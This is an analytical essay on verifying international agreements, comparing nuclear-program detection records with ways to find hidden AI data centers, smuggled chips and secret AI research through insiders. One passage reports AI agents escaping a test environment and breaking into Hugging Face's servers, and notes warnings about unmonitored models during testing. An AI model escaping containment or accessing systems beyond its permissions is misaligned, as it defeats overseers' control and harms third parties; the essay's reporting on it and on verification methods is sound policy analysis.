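Alex Bollfrass, writing for the political science site Good Authority, compared how well American, British and German agencies tracked nuclear programs during the Cold War. By his calculation, American and British estimates were right well over 90 percent of the time, while the German ones were wrong about half the time. Judging intentions is harder. *Learning to Predict Proliferation* (2021) draws on nearly 200 American assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of what foreign governments intended. Close to 80 percent of those that could be tested were correct, and accuracy improved greatly after the late 1950s.

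High scores like these can conceal serious failures. Suppose 5 countries out of 100 have a secret program. An analyst who says that no country has one will be right 95 percent of the time but miss every program. Bollfrass also found that since the 1960s agencies had underestimated a country's progress ten times as often as they had overestimated it. By that standard, the American overestimate of Iraq's weapons programs in 2003 was unusual.

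He found that stricter IAEA inspections tended to go with better intelligence estimates. Inspectors may therefore contribute more than Baker's count implies, because their presence at open sites makes secret work harder to hide. Agencies were less accurate about programs that relied heavily on imports, even though imports leave a trail. Libya may help explain this, since American analysts knew fairly well what it had bought but not whether it could make the equipment work.

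Hansen (2011), in *Intelligence and Nuclear Proliferation*, judges that American agencies were right about secret nuclear programs more often than not. He used to produce such estimates for the US government, so he is partly assessing his own profession. His account of India is more mixed. The United States missed India's preparations for nuclear tests in 1974, when analysts thought the drilling was a search for water or oil, and again in 1998. It detected preparations in 1982 and 1995, and both times India called off the tests after learning that Washington knew.

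### How long detection took

The table below gives approximate dates for cases described in earlier sections. Detection means that a foreign government or the IAEA recognized what the work was for, even if it did not yet know the details. Action means the first serious attempt to stop, inspect or expose the work. The table omits Taiwan's second attempt because its starting date is uncertain.

| Program | Work began | Detected | Years to detection | Years from detection to action |
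|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel's Dimona reactor | 1957 | 1960 | 3 | Under 1 (American visits) |
| South Korea's plutonium project | Early 1970s | 1974 | 2–4 | Under 1 (pressure on Seoul and its suppliers) |
| Soviet biological weapons | 1971 | 1989 | 18 | Under 1 (private protest) |
| South Africa's bombs | 1974 | 1977 | 3 | Under 1 (pressure over a test site) |
| Iraq's uranium enrichment | 1982 | 1991 | 9 | Under 1 (inspections and threat of sanctions) |
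| Iran's centrifuges | 1987 | 2001 | 14 | 1–2 (visit to Natanz) |
| North Korea's undeclared plutonium | 1989 | 1992 | 3 | Under 1 (request for a special inspection) |
| Libya's centrifuges | 1995 | 2000 | 5 | Over 3 (seizure of a shipment) |
| Syria's reactor | 2001 | 2007 | 6 | Under 1 (Israeli air strike) |
| North Korea's Kangson plant | 2001 | 2010 | 9 | No known action |
| Iran's Fordow plant | 2006–07 | 2009 | 2–3 | Under 1 (public announcement) |

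The median time to detection is about five years. Governments usually responded within a year of detecting a program, but the response soon ended the work in only four cases: South Korea, Iraq, Libya and Syria. Israel, South Africa and the Soviet Union continued their programs. Findlay's *Proliferation Alert! The IAEA and Non-Compliance Reporting* found that none of the IAEA's cases had followed the procedure set out in its statute and safeguards agreements. A government that discovers a violation therefore cannot predict how long the international response will take.

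Several of these dates are disputable. The CIA learned in 1989 that Khan was supplying Iran. If a report about a supplier counts as detection, the time to detect Iran's program falls from 14 years to 2. Hansen writes that American agencies were convinced by the late 1950s that Israel had a secret weapons program. But the committee that reviewed the matter in 1961 thought the agencies had discovered it late, and its members were much closer to the events than Hansen. Detecting the program even a year or two earlier could have mattered, because Dimona was still vulnerable to outside pressure at that time.

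The most important measure of detection is whether it comes before the program is finished. Baker gives an example from the INF Treaty, under which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their intermediate-range missiles. The United States accused Russia of cheating about five years after Russia started developing a banned missile. But Russia needed about two more years to finish testing, and five years after the accusation it had reportedly deployed fewer than 100 of the missiles. The United States was slow, but it probably found out before the missile gave Russia a substantial advantage.

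### The programs nobody found

All these figures come from programs that somebody eventually discovered or revealed, so the true delays are probably longer. If it takes a median of five years to find a secret program, about half of those that began five years ago are still hidden.

Baker gives some reasons to expect few undiscovered nuclear programs. A government that wants the bomb for deterrence or prestige gains little unless others know it has it. Programs also come to light when leaders or their interests change, as happened to varying degrees in Yugoslavia, Brazil, South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

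These reasons apply best to programs that succeeded or ended long ago, and much less to those still under way or quietly abandoned by governments that don't want to discuss them. Israel and South Africa did not promptly announce their nuclear weapons even after building them. More biological weapons programs may have escaped notice, because these weapons bring little prestige and a state that has promised not to make them has strong reasons to stay silent.

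Outsiders can also find one part of a program and miss the rest. On the second day of the 1991 Gulf War, according to RAND's *Deception in Covert Nuclear Weapons Development* (2016), American defense officials claimed to have crippled Iraq's small nuclear program. The program was much larger and less damaged than they thought. Finished weapons may be even harder to find than factories. The National Academies consider an informant the surest way to locate a hidden stockpile, because guarding one takes few people and little activity.

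Nobody can rule out hidden AI facilities with full confidence either, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (2026).

### Combining channels and years

Suppose a verifier relies on three channels. Satellite images have a 30 percent chance of exposing a program, purchase records 40 percent and informants 50 percent. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them fail is:

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.21

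If informants, images and purchase records fail independently, the chance that at least one exposes a program is 79 percent. But they may fail together, because a government that builds underground, makes its own equipment and employs only a few trusted people weakens all three. In the worst case, images and purchase records expose only programs that informants would also expose, so a planner who doesn't know how much the failures overlap can count on a combined chance of only 50 percent.

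Detection channels can also be more effective together than their separate detection rates suggest. In Syria, analysts needed both satellite images and photographs taken inside the building to identify the reactor.

Time matters as much as the number of channels. If a program has a 20 percent chance of detection each year, and the years are independent, its chance of detection within *n* years is:

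1 − 0.8^*n*

| Length of program | Chance of detection before it ends |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 20% |
| 3 years | 49% |
| 5 years | 67% |
| 10 years | 89% |

Slow programs will probably be caught, but a fast one may finish before anyone detects it. North Korea took about 19 months to turn a fuel workshop at Yongbyon into a centrifuge plant, and at this rate a project of that length would have only a 30 percent chance of being detected. Other governments also need time to respond. If they need a year to stop a three-year project, they must find it within the first two years, and they have a 36 percent chance of doing so.

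The yearly chance of detection is unlikely to stay constant. It should rise as a project hires more people and places more orders, and fall once construction ends. Iraq's enrichment work lasted nine years before inspectors uncovered it. A 20 percent yearly chance would have meant an 87 percent chance of detection within nine years, so the real chance was probably much lower.

### Will secret programs become easier to hide?

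New technology could make weapons programs harder or easier to detect. AI might replace some of the experts a program needs, and 3D printing might let it make centrifuge parts without suspicious imports. But AI can also help analysts search satellite images and trade data. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) presents a mathematical model of this competition between concealment and detection.

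They give each side a score. Concealment starts at 20 and detection at 50, reflecting the common view that detection is well ahead today. Concealment then rises quickly and levels off below 120, because even excellent designs do not remove the need for materials and machinery. Detection improves in occasional jumps, since governments have tended to upgrade it after a crisis. If *G* is the concealment score minus the detection score, the chance of detecting a program is:

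0.1 + 0.9 / (1 + e^(0.4*G*))

This gives 98 percent when concealment is 10 points behind, 55 percent when the scores are equal, and 12 percent when concealment is 10 points ahead.

Allison and Herzog estimate the chance that at least one secret weapons program escapes detection within ten years. They assume that a state somewhere in the world starts a secret program about once every 20 years. In some runs they let this rate rise as much as fourfold once concealment is far ahead of detection, because more governments might then take the risk. They also compare ordinary improvements in detection, worth 9 points over the decade, with a crash program that begins in the first year and is worth 32 points.

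| Concealment technology doubles every | Ordinary detection | Crash program | Ordinary detection, more attempts | Crash program, more attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36 months | 16% | Under 1% | 16% | Under 1% |
| 25 months | 23% | 12% | 30% | 12% |
| 7 months | 33% | 32% | 76% | 59% |

The crash program nearly eliminates the risk when concealment improves slowly. It makes little difference when concealment improves at the fastest rate, unless attempts also increase. At that rate, by the model's equations, concealment overtakes detection after about 13 months with ordinary improvements and 17 months with the crash program. Allison and Herzog conclude that in that case governments would gain more from controlling the technology itself and reducing other states' reasons to want a bomb.

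Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to organize thinking, not as a forecast, and its percentages deserve little weight. The starting scores imply that detection is practically certain today, which does not fit the long delays in Iraq and Syria. They set how sharply the probability of detection changes with the gap by using the IAEA's goal of a 90 percent chance of catching a diversion. That goal applies to material at declared sites, where the agency's record is far better than at secret ones.

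Allison and Herzog checked their rate of attempts partly against four secret programs uncovered since 1991, a list that omits Libya. They also give each program a single chance of detection, so in their model a ten-year effort is no easier to catch than a one-year effort. The 76 percent figure depends on how many more governments would try, and they chose that number because it seemed plausible, without a historical precedent to base it on.

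At least one of their tests of the model also looks wrong. They write that raising the minimum chance of detection from 10 to 15 percent would halve the expected number of undetected programs in the fastest scenarios. Their formula gives a reduction of only about 6 percent.

The three growth rates kept the same order of risk in all of Allison and Herzog's tests. They also found that when concealment is improving fast, introducing a better detection method two years sooner reduces the risk more than making it twice as effective. This finding depends less on the exact scores, and it agrees with the simpler calculation above, in which a fast program can finish before anyone notices it.

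## Could a hidden AI data center be found in the same ways?

A centrifuge plant that makes enough uranium for ten bombs a year needs about 300 kilowatts of electricity. A data center with 100,000 H100 chips needs about 400 times as much. Satellite images would probably show the building, but it would look much like the hundreds of lawful data centers already in use. The search gets harder if a government spreads its chips across smaller sites, or if better software lets it do the same work with fewer chips.

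### Images and heat

Nearly all the electricity a chip uses turns into heat, so cooling equipment is the main outward sign of a data center. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, a site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and could fit into 2,000 square meters. It would normally need cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which would look odd on such a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, but only 3 percent of smaller ones do. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or hotel, and one with 100 needs only ordinary air conditioning.

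A test of automatic image recognition fits this pattern. Joshua Clymer's program for finding data centers in satellite images detected all those above 10 megawatts in the sample but none of the four smaller ones. Four sites are too few to establish a general limit, and their owners were presumably not hiding them. The result also leaves out false alarms, which matter a lot when analysts search a whole country. On the other hand, intelligence agencies may have better images and methods.

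The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty for this purpose. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says that data centers with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and those with 10,000 probably fairly easy. It says that the difficulty is uncertain for sites with 1,000 chips, and that those with fewer than 100 would be hard to find. But the draft relies on each country's own authorities to help inspectors find the smaller sites, and a government hiding a site would not help. *How to Catch a GPU* reaches a more cautious conclusion, that nobody could rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

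### Electricity

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) estimates that 5,000 H100 chips need about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes. At that rate, 100,000 chips need 120 megawatts. One estimate, discussed below, is that China could hide 1.5 million H100-equivalents, which would need 1,800 megawatts if they were all H100s.

Newer chips need less. Scher and Thiergart cite a trend in which computing power per watt grows about 1.6-fold a year. With chips four years newer than the H100, the same capacity would need:

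1,800 MW / 1.6^4 ≈ 275 MW

This is slightly more heat than a reactor gives off while making enough plutonium for ten bombs a year, and the National Academies consider such a reactor practically impossible to hide. But unlike a reactor, the chips could be spread across dozens of sites of 6 megawatts each. The trend also weakens the satellite limit. If the trend has held since the H100 came out in 2022, a 10-megawatt site could now hold over 50,000 H100-equivalents instead of about 10,000.

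A verifier could also search utility records for buildings that draw a lot of power day and night, since most commercial buildings use much less at night. The search would also find cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and some factories, which have the same pattern. The United States alone has at least 137 cryptocurrency mines, with a combined capacity of over 10,000 megawatts.

The number of candidates depends on how large a site must be to matter. *How to Catch a GPU* cites a 2023 estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts, which was probably an undercount even then. The IAEA carried out nearly 3,000 field verifications in 2025, so a similar agency could plausibly visit every site on such a list. It would struggle to visit the 10,000 to 30,000 data centers above 0.1 megawatts. These figures also cover only buildings already identified as data centers. Utility records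 would have to come from the country under suspicion, whose government could withhold or falsify them.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Scher and Thiergart would monitor both data centers and chips, but they expect chip tracking to be more reliable. One reason is distributed training, in which chips at several sites work together to train one AI model. A government that needed 100,000 H100s could divide them among 20 sites with 5,000 each. Even if this raised the cost by 30 percent, Scher and Thiergart think a determined government would pay it and could probably hide each site. Google had trained its Gemini models across several data centers by 2024, though it connected them with its own fast network.

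Searching for buildings would also mean inspecting many that have nothing to do with AI. In 2024, other kinds of computing used over 80 percent of data center power. Some non-AI data centers run classified government networks, which no government would readily open to foreigners. If inspectors tracked AI chips from the factory, they could avoid inspecting most of these buildings.

The supply chain makes this possible. Fewer than 20 factories make the chips, and TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes nearly all the most advanced ones. Only three companies make the high-speed memory that AI chips need, and only ASML, a Dutch company, makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. Uranium has no comparable bottleneck, since Iraq could extract its own at a fertilizer factory.

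China is building its own AI chip supply chain, so inspectors would need access to Chinese factories too. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. A secret AI chip factory is hard to imagine at present because it would be so large and complex, but it would become more plausible if simpler chips were enough for dangerous work.

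Chips made before an agreement are a bigger problem. As in South Africa, inspectors would have to establish what the country had at the start. *How to Catch a GPU* reports that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the company that owns them. It had located the data centers for only about 15 percent of the chips, though it looked only for the largest sites. So far, sales records have accounted for many more chips than images have.

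Of the 4.5 million chips without a named owner, 1.12 million are in China. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that investigators could trace all but about a million of the 4.5 million, and uses that remainder as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. The limit holds only if the known owners are honest, because a company can move chips registered in its name to a secret site.

Inspectors would therefore have to check that chips stay where their owners say they are. They could count the chips in each data center and install cameras, as the IAEA does with nuclear material. Alternatively, the chips could exchange signals with servers around the world, and the delay would show roughly how far each chip is from each server. Governments could start counting chips and installing cameras immediately, but the signal method requires better protection against tampering than current chips have.

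### Smuggling as a test

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents (90 percent range 290,000 to 1.6 million) had still entered China illegally by the end of 2025, making up roughly a third of the country's AI computing power.

Epoch AI estimated the total in two ways. The first method started with public allegations of diverted or missing chips, which came to nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounted this figure because many allegations are unproven and some of the chips may never have reached China, then scaled up the result to allow for smuggling that nobody noticed, which gave about 530,000. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China by the volume each might handle and added chips that bypassed the dealers, which gave about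 700,000.

The two results are close, but both have very wide ranges. The first depends on the share of smuggling that is detected, for which Epoch AI used a central guess of 25 percent, based partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud. If investigators had correctly identified 150,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, the true total would be about 190,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent, 600,000 at 25 percent, and 1.5 million at 10 percent. Epoch AI's total relies on a guess about detection, so nobody can use it to measure how well detection works.

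Earlier estimates were lower. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024. Epoch AI's figure for that year is only slightly higher, but Epoch AI used part of the CNAS method, so the agreement is not independent confirmation. Most of the increase over the earlier estimates comes from 2025, when the United States tightened its export controls and smugglers moved more powerful chips.

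Individual cases are more useful for judging which records work. Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to Bloomberg, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at the company's sites. IAEA inspectors compare a plant's books with its stock in the same way. The comparison shows that about 50,000 processors are unaccounted for, but not where they went, and Epoch AI considers it possible that none reached China.

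US prosecutors have accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of equipment through a front company. They allege that most of the servers the front company ordered went to China, including $510 million worth that arrived in April and May 2025.

Mismatches between two countries' customs records can also expose hidden trade. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers this gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggling, though gaps can also arise when customs agencies classify the same goods differently.

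Public documents capture only a tiny part of the trade. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched about six months of Chinese procurement records and found that universities and research institutes had bought 56 restricted Nvidia chips. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia, worth about $13.4 million. C4ADS says these findings almost certainly understate the total, so although they prove that the trade exists, they don't help much in estimating its size.

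An AI agreement might detect hidden chips better than export controls have, because inspectors could count chips at factories and data centers on both sides. American officials who enforce the export controls have no general access to Chinese data centers. But a secret government project could be harder to detect than the smuggling has been. Reselling these chips is legal inside China, so dealers advertise and journalists can interview them, while a secret project would have no need to attract customers. Most of the evidence about smuggling also concerns how chips left lawful trade, not where they are now.

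### Inside a suspect site

IAEA inspectors found uranium particles at Turquzabad after Iran had emptied the warehouse, but AI chips leave no such trace. If a government removed its chips before inspectors arrived, the inspectors might still find heavy electrical equipment and cooling pipes. These would suggest a data center, much as the enormous power supply at Tarmiya suggested that the site was not a transformer factory. Older satellite images could also help disprove a cover story, as they did in Syria. But nothing left in the building would show which model the chips had trained.

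Even when the chips are still there, inspectors cannot tell by looking at them whether they are serving customers or training a forbidden model. Baker and colleagues therefore separate the search for hidden sites from three checks on known ones. Inspectors would confirm that declared models and their outputs came from the declared computing, check that those models follow the rules, and account for all other computing at the known data centers.

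The last of these checks resembles the IAEA's material balance, with computing time in place of uranium. For example, 100,000 chips running for 90 days provide 216 million chip-hours. If the verifier can confirm what the chips did for 95 percent of that time, the remaining 10.8 million chip-hours equal the work of 5,000 chips over the whole period. As with South Africa's enrichment waste, a small percentage error at a large facility can hide a sizable amount. A verifier would therefore need either very accurate measurements or a rule that only very large projects could break.

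Baker and colleagues call their six verification methods layers because they intend each one, whether it relies on devices or people, to cover every task. A government would then have to defeat all six. If it altered a chip's internal records, for example, a separate sensor might measure more power use than those records implied. Re-running part of a declared task on computers that both sides trust would be another check.

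The verification layers probably back each other up less when a site is hidden. A verifier can't attach sensors to chips it hasn't found, although monitoring known chips makes them harder to move somewhere secret. To find hidden sites, it would have to rely more on people and intelligence, supported by supplier records, satellite images and inspections.

### How much could stay hidden?

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* described a scenario called Plan A, in which the United States and China monitor each other's chips and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group offers it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group believes people can't prevent superintelligence but can slow it down enough to prepare.

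In a supplement on secret projects, the group considers a case in which China starts diverting chips a year before the agreement. It estimates with 80 percent confidence that China could obtain between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of a violation. The estimate assumes that both governments carry out their plans competently. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, so the range would be 200,000 to 2.8 million. The group's central estimate is about 1.5 million, before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project.

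The wording matters because American agencies could have strong suspicions but still lack unambiguous evidence. They were in roughly this position with the building at Al Kibar before they obtained photographs of its interior.

In *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the scenario's text, writes that the plan could track down 98.5 percent of existing chips. The remaining 1.5 percent is near the top of the group's range. He reports that the group calculated a project of this size would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage.

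A researcher at MIRI guesses that between 10,000 and 500,000 H100-equivalents would escape monitoring under its draft treaty, while admitting that nobody knows.

| Estimate | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents | Chips smuggled into China through 2025 |
| *How to Catch a GPU* | About 1 million chips | Chips worldwide that investigators might not trace to an owner |
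| AI Futures Project | 0.1 to 1.4% of world AI computing power | What China could divert without unambiguous evidence |
| MIRI researcher | 10,000 to 500,000 H100-equivalents | Chips that would escape monitoring under the draft treaty |

The MIRI guess looks optimistic because smugglers have probably already brought more than 500,000 H100-equivalents into China, and inspectors would have to find many of them for the guess to hold. The researcher expects the hidden stock to shrink as chips break down, though nobody has good figures on how fast. Highly enriched uranium, by contrast, stays usable for far longer than any agreement is likely to last.

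### A shrinking target

A nuclear bomb physically requires a minimum amount of uranium or plutonium, so the IAEA has been able to keep its thresholds about the same for decades. There is no fixed minimum amount of computing for AI, because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, and they expect automated AI research to speed this up.

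Suppose a dangerous model takes 100,000 H100s to train today. If the required computing falls threefold each year and chips become 1.6 times as energy-efficient, the power needed after *n* years is:

120 MW / (3 × 1.6)^*n*

| Years from now | H100-equivalents needed | Power needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 120 MW |
| 1 | 33,000 | 25 MW |
| 2 | 11,000 | 5 MW |
| 3 | 3,700 | 1 MW |
| 4 | 1,200 | 0.2 MW |

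The project's power use drops below 10 megawatts, the limit in Clymer's test, after about 19 months. After three years, the project needs fewer chips than the lowest estimate of how many could stay hidden. A verifier would have to monitor smaller and smaller sites, which would increasingly intrude on privacy and put commercial secrets at risk.

This calculation assumes that the secret project gets every new chip and algorithm. If inspectors controlled the supply of new chips, the project would have to keep using its old ones, with their higher power use. Larger lawful projects would benefit from the same algorithms and could stay ahead. That would be enough for an agreement meant only to stop a cheater from taking the lead, but not for one meant to keep anyone from gaining a particular capability.

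Plan A tries to slow the trend by letting countries add monitored chips while tightly restricting research on better algorithms. It argues that new algorithms would spread to secret projects but new chips would not. One objection is that if the agreement collapsed, governments could quickly redirect the much larger stock of chips to the work it had prohibited. A secret team might also rediscover the restricted algorithms on its own. According to early research that MIRI cites, about two-thirds of recent AI advances took less computing power to develop than 16 H100s provide. Satellites and power meters would not detect a project that small.

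## Would insiders expose a secret AI research project?

A government could break a limit on AI research with a small team, an ordinary office and a single server. Other governments would then depend heavily on an insider to tell them. They can reasonably hope for one while a project needs hundreds of skilled people, but less so as AI systems take over those people's work.

### Why research is hard to see

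Many recent AI advances took few chips to develop. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a finding that about half of the advances behind two large language models needed less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, and eight H100s fit in one server. Scher, who works at MIRI, knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small in the world.

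Forbidden research also looks like work that an agreement would allow. Under MIRI's draft, a company such as OpenAI would have to stop making its models more capable but could keep selling the ones it has. Its engineers would still write code and run tests, and a forbidden training method might take up only a few pages in a huge amount of permitted code. Inspectors would see people typing, with no telltale equipment like the power supply at Tarmiya.

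A small team eventually needs more chips, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones and researchers have to test them at scale. Scher proposes that inspectors review the code for training runs on monitored chips, probably with automated tools, to look for unfamiliar methods. A team could then experiment in secret but couldn't use the largest data centers to apply what it learned. It could still use hidden data centers, which Scher considers the most difficult problem.

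### Reaching the people involved

Scher lists 28 measures, some not yet ready for use. He expects whistleblowers and traditional intelligence work to be the most effective ways to find hidden projects.

Whistleblowers would need an anonymous way to report and a good reason to take the risk. Scher suggests modeling rewards on a US Securities and Exchange Commission program that gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out over $2 billion since 2010. A government caught hiding research may never pay a penalty, so other governments would have to fund the rewards. Scher also suggests offering asylum to informants and their families.

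Intelligence agencies could watch known experts, look for unusual hiring or chip rentals, and talk to people close to the researchers. Inspectors could also interview the researchers, as Chemical Weapons Convention inspectors can already do with staff at the sites they inspect. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct, but witnesses would then have to speak in front of the officials they have most reason to fear.

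Better lie detection would help, though it could not support an accusation by itself. According to *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan, 2026), one AI system that reads faces told liars from truth-tellers with 98 percent accuracy in a laboratory. Suppose inspectors used it on 5,000 researchers, 20 of whom were hiding a secret project, and it misjudged 2 percent of each group. It would flag nearly all of the 20 but also about 100 honest people, so only one in six people flagged would be lying. Mulligan expects such systems to do worse outside the laboratory.

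Scher would also place resident auditors at companies openly covered by an agreement. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. An auditor who spends months among researchers may hear things that nobody would put in a report, and employees would know whom to approach. But auditors can't watch a project they don't know exists, and foreign auditors could expose trade secrets. Scher also warns that governments could misuse some of his measures for political repression.

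### How many people would know

Nobody has a firm count of the researchers who matter to AI progress, and the estimates here are all rough. MIRI's draft treaty puts the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000, and reports a common belief that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to progress. Scher's broader estimate is thousands or tens of thousands. One MIRI researcher guesses, admittedly from gut feeling, that if the top 500 people stopped, algorithms would improve at about a third of the current rate.

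A small group is easier to watch, but it also contains fewer people who might talk. Suppose each of *N* insiders has the same chance *p* of informing outsiders in any year, and they decide independently. The chance that at least one does so within *t* years is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*N* × *t*)

The table applies this to a three-year project.

| People who know | Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance a year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500,000 |
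|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | Over 99% | 78% | 3% |
| 500 | 78% | 14% | Under 1% |
| 50 | 14% | 1% | Under 1% |

The first two rates are invented. The third is close to that of the Soviet biological weapons program before Vladimir Pasechnik defected. It is probably too low for AI, because most Soviet staff knew only part of the secret and some earlier leaks were ignored. Insiders also influence one another, since a scandal may prompt several people to talk and an arrest may silence the rest. Still, the results vary so widely that the number of insiders is a poor guide to the chance of exposure unless one also knows how free they feel to speak.

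### Reasons to talk and to stay silent

Optimists expect AI researchers to leak a secret project because their profession is small and internationally connected. The Manhattan Project, the American program that built the first atomic bombs, leaked despite wartime secrecy. Two of its physicists, Klaus Fuchs and Ted Hall, separately gave the Soviet Union the design of the plutonium bomb, mainly out of political conviction. Hall was 19 when he approached a Soviet representative in New York. The project needed scientists too urgently to be choosy about whom it hired, and a secret AI project might have the same problem.

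Many AI researchers are uneasy about their work, and some have said so publicly. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, accusing it and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, reports that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight and that two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with him. But Coxon was criticizing a race the companies were running openly, and it is harder to expose a secret project.

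OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers around the start of October 2026 is less encouraging. Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni had helped investigate an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, an AI development hub. Korbak was the technical contact for METR, a nonprofit that OpenAI had brought in to examine the incident. He says OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Balesni says OpenAI accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups, and he denies sharing its intellectual property. Jasmine Wang, the third researcher, says she lost her job over access to an executive's email, although she had asked the IT department to remove that access.

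Korbak, Wang and Balesni warn in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their former colleagues no longer know what is permitted and have become afraid to speak. OpenAI denies punishing anyone for speaking out and calls the matter a "breach of trust", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company told NPR, in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), that the three fired researchers had each broken its policies more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. It has given few specifics, so outsiders cannot easily judge which account is right.

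Whichever side is right, other employees, including any who are thinking of contacting an inspector, will draw conclusions about the risks of talking to outsiders. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, OpenAI reportedly checked the researchers' personal phones and found disappearing messages turned on in their chats with a researcher at another safety organization. Constantin also describes a letter in which 20 members of Congress cite press reports that two employees warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Insiders had apparently seen the danger early, but their warnings stayed inside the company.

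On the other hand, the three researchers published their side within about two weeks of losing their jobs, and members of Congress took up their case. Their careers show how connected the field is. Korbak had worked at Anthropic, Wang had led a team at the British government's AI safety institute, and Balesni had helped found an independent research group. Someone had also leaked information about a possible new OpenAI model design to the press, and the three say they don't know who.

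A secret government project could remove most of these protections. Its staff might face prison instead of dismissal, and in some countries no newspaper or legislature could take up their complaint. Others would stay silent out of loyalty, especially if they believed a rival was cheating too.

Mulligan, a RAND researcher and former CIA officer, nevertheless argues in the CIA's journal that human sources will become more important. He expects AI to make good technical intelligence cheap and widely available, so any advantage will have to come from what only people can report, such as leaders' intentions. Governments may also flood their networks with fake calls and documents, and a human source could say which are real. He also argues that old methods, such as leaving a message at an agreed hiding place, will be useful if nobody can trust electronic communication.

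But Mulligan also expects AI to make spies easier to catch, because cameras and small drones can follow intelligence officers while software identifies possible meetings with agents. He writes that imprisonment is the "gentlest outcome" for an agent whose contact is discovered. He suggests telling worried AI workers that only the United States can develop the technology carefully. An international agency could not use that argument, though it might appeal to the same worries.

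### When AI does the research

AI systems do a growing share of AI research, which leaves fewer people who could expose a secret project. At the highest rate in the table, cutting the number of insiders from 500 to 50 lowers the chance of a leak from 78 to 14 percent. Scher writes that most AI research needs both experts and chips until models become capable enough, and only chips after that. An agency can't recruit or interview copies of a model if it hasn't found the server they run on. It also learns little from watching well-known experts if the project no longer needs them.

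The project would still need people to choose its goals, obtain the chips, and keep the building powered and guarded. But the electricians and guards could believe they worked at an ordinary data center, and only a few trusted officials might know the truth. Mulligan concedes that intelligence from human sources is worth less overall when fewer people have access to secrets. He argues that each additional source can still provide a decisive advantage, but this does not make an agency any more likely to find such a source.

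Automating AI research could make declared companies easier to monitor. Scher notes that intensive monitoring of AI systems raises fewer legal and ethical objections than monitoring people, and software could search what the models write for signs of forbidden research. He also proposes trying to prevent the development and spread of models that can automate such research. These measures would work best if governments reached an agreement while research still depended on people.

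### Judging a tip

An agency that offers rewards and anonymity will also attract false reports. Mulligan warns that AI can help fabricators invent a plausible career, answer questions consistently and produce convincing photographs. Detailed reports helped persuade analysts to believe Curveball, the informant who falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile weapons laboratories, and detail should now be treated as even weaker evidence. Analysts trusted photographs of Syria's reactor partly because the windows and ducts they showed matched satellite images. A forger could now generate photographs from such images, so a match would be convincing only if it involved something the forger could not have looked up.

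The IAEA's review of each country, called state evaluation, offers one way to check. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) describes three streams of information: what the state reports; what the agency collects itself, mainly through inspections; and other sources, including published material and what governments volunteer about one another. Analysts compare the streams roughly once a year. Software gathers relevant news, scientific papers and social media posts twice a day, and an analyst assigned to the country confirms or discards each item.

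For AI, Krawec recommends combining open sources, voluntary disclosures and outside checks such as inspections or chip monitoring. She thinks independent researchers could build a public database soon, but mandatory hardware inventories would require a central agency with the power to demand them. Her list does not explicitly include confidential tips from governments, which prompted most of the IAEA's investigations of undeclared facilities. An AI agency would also need a way to handle such tips.

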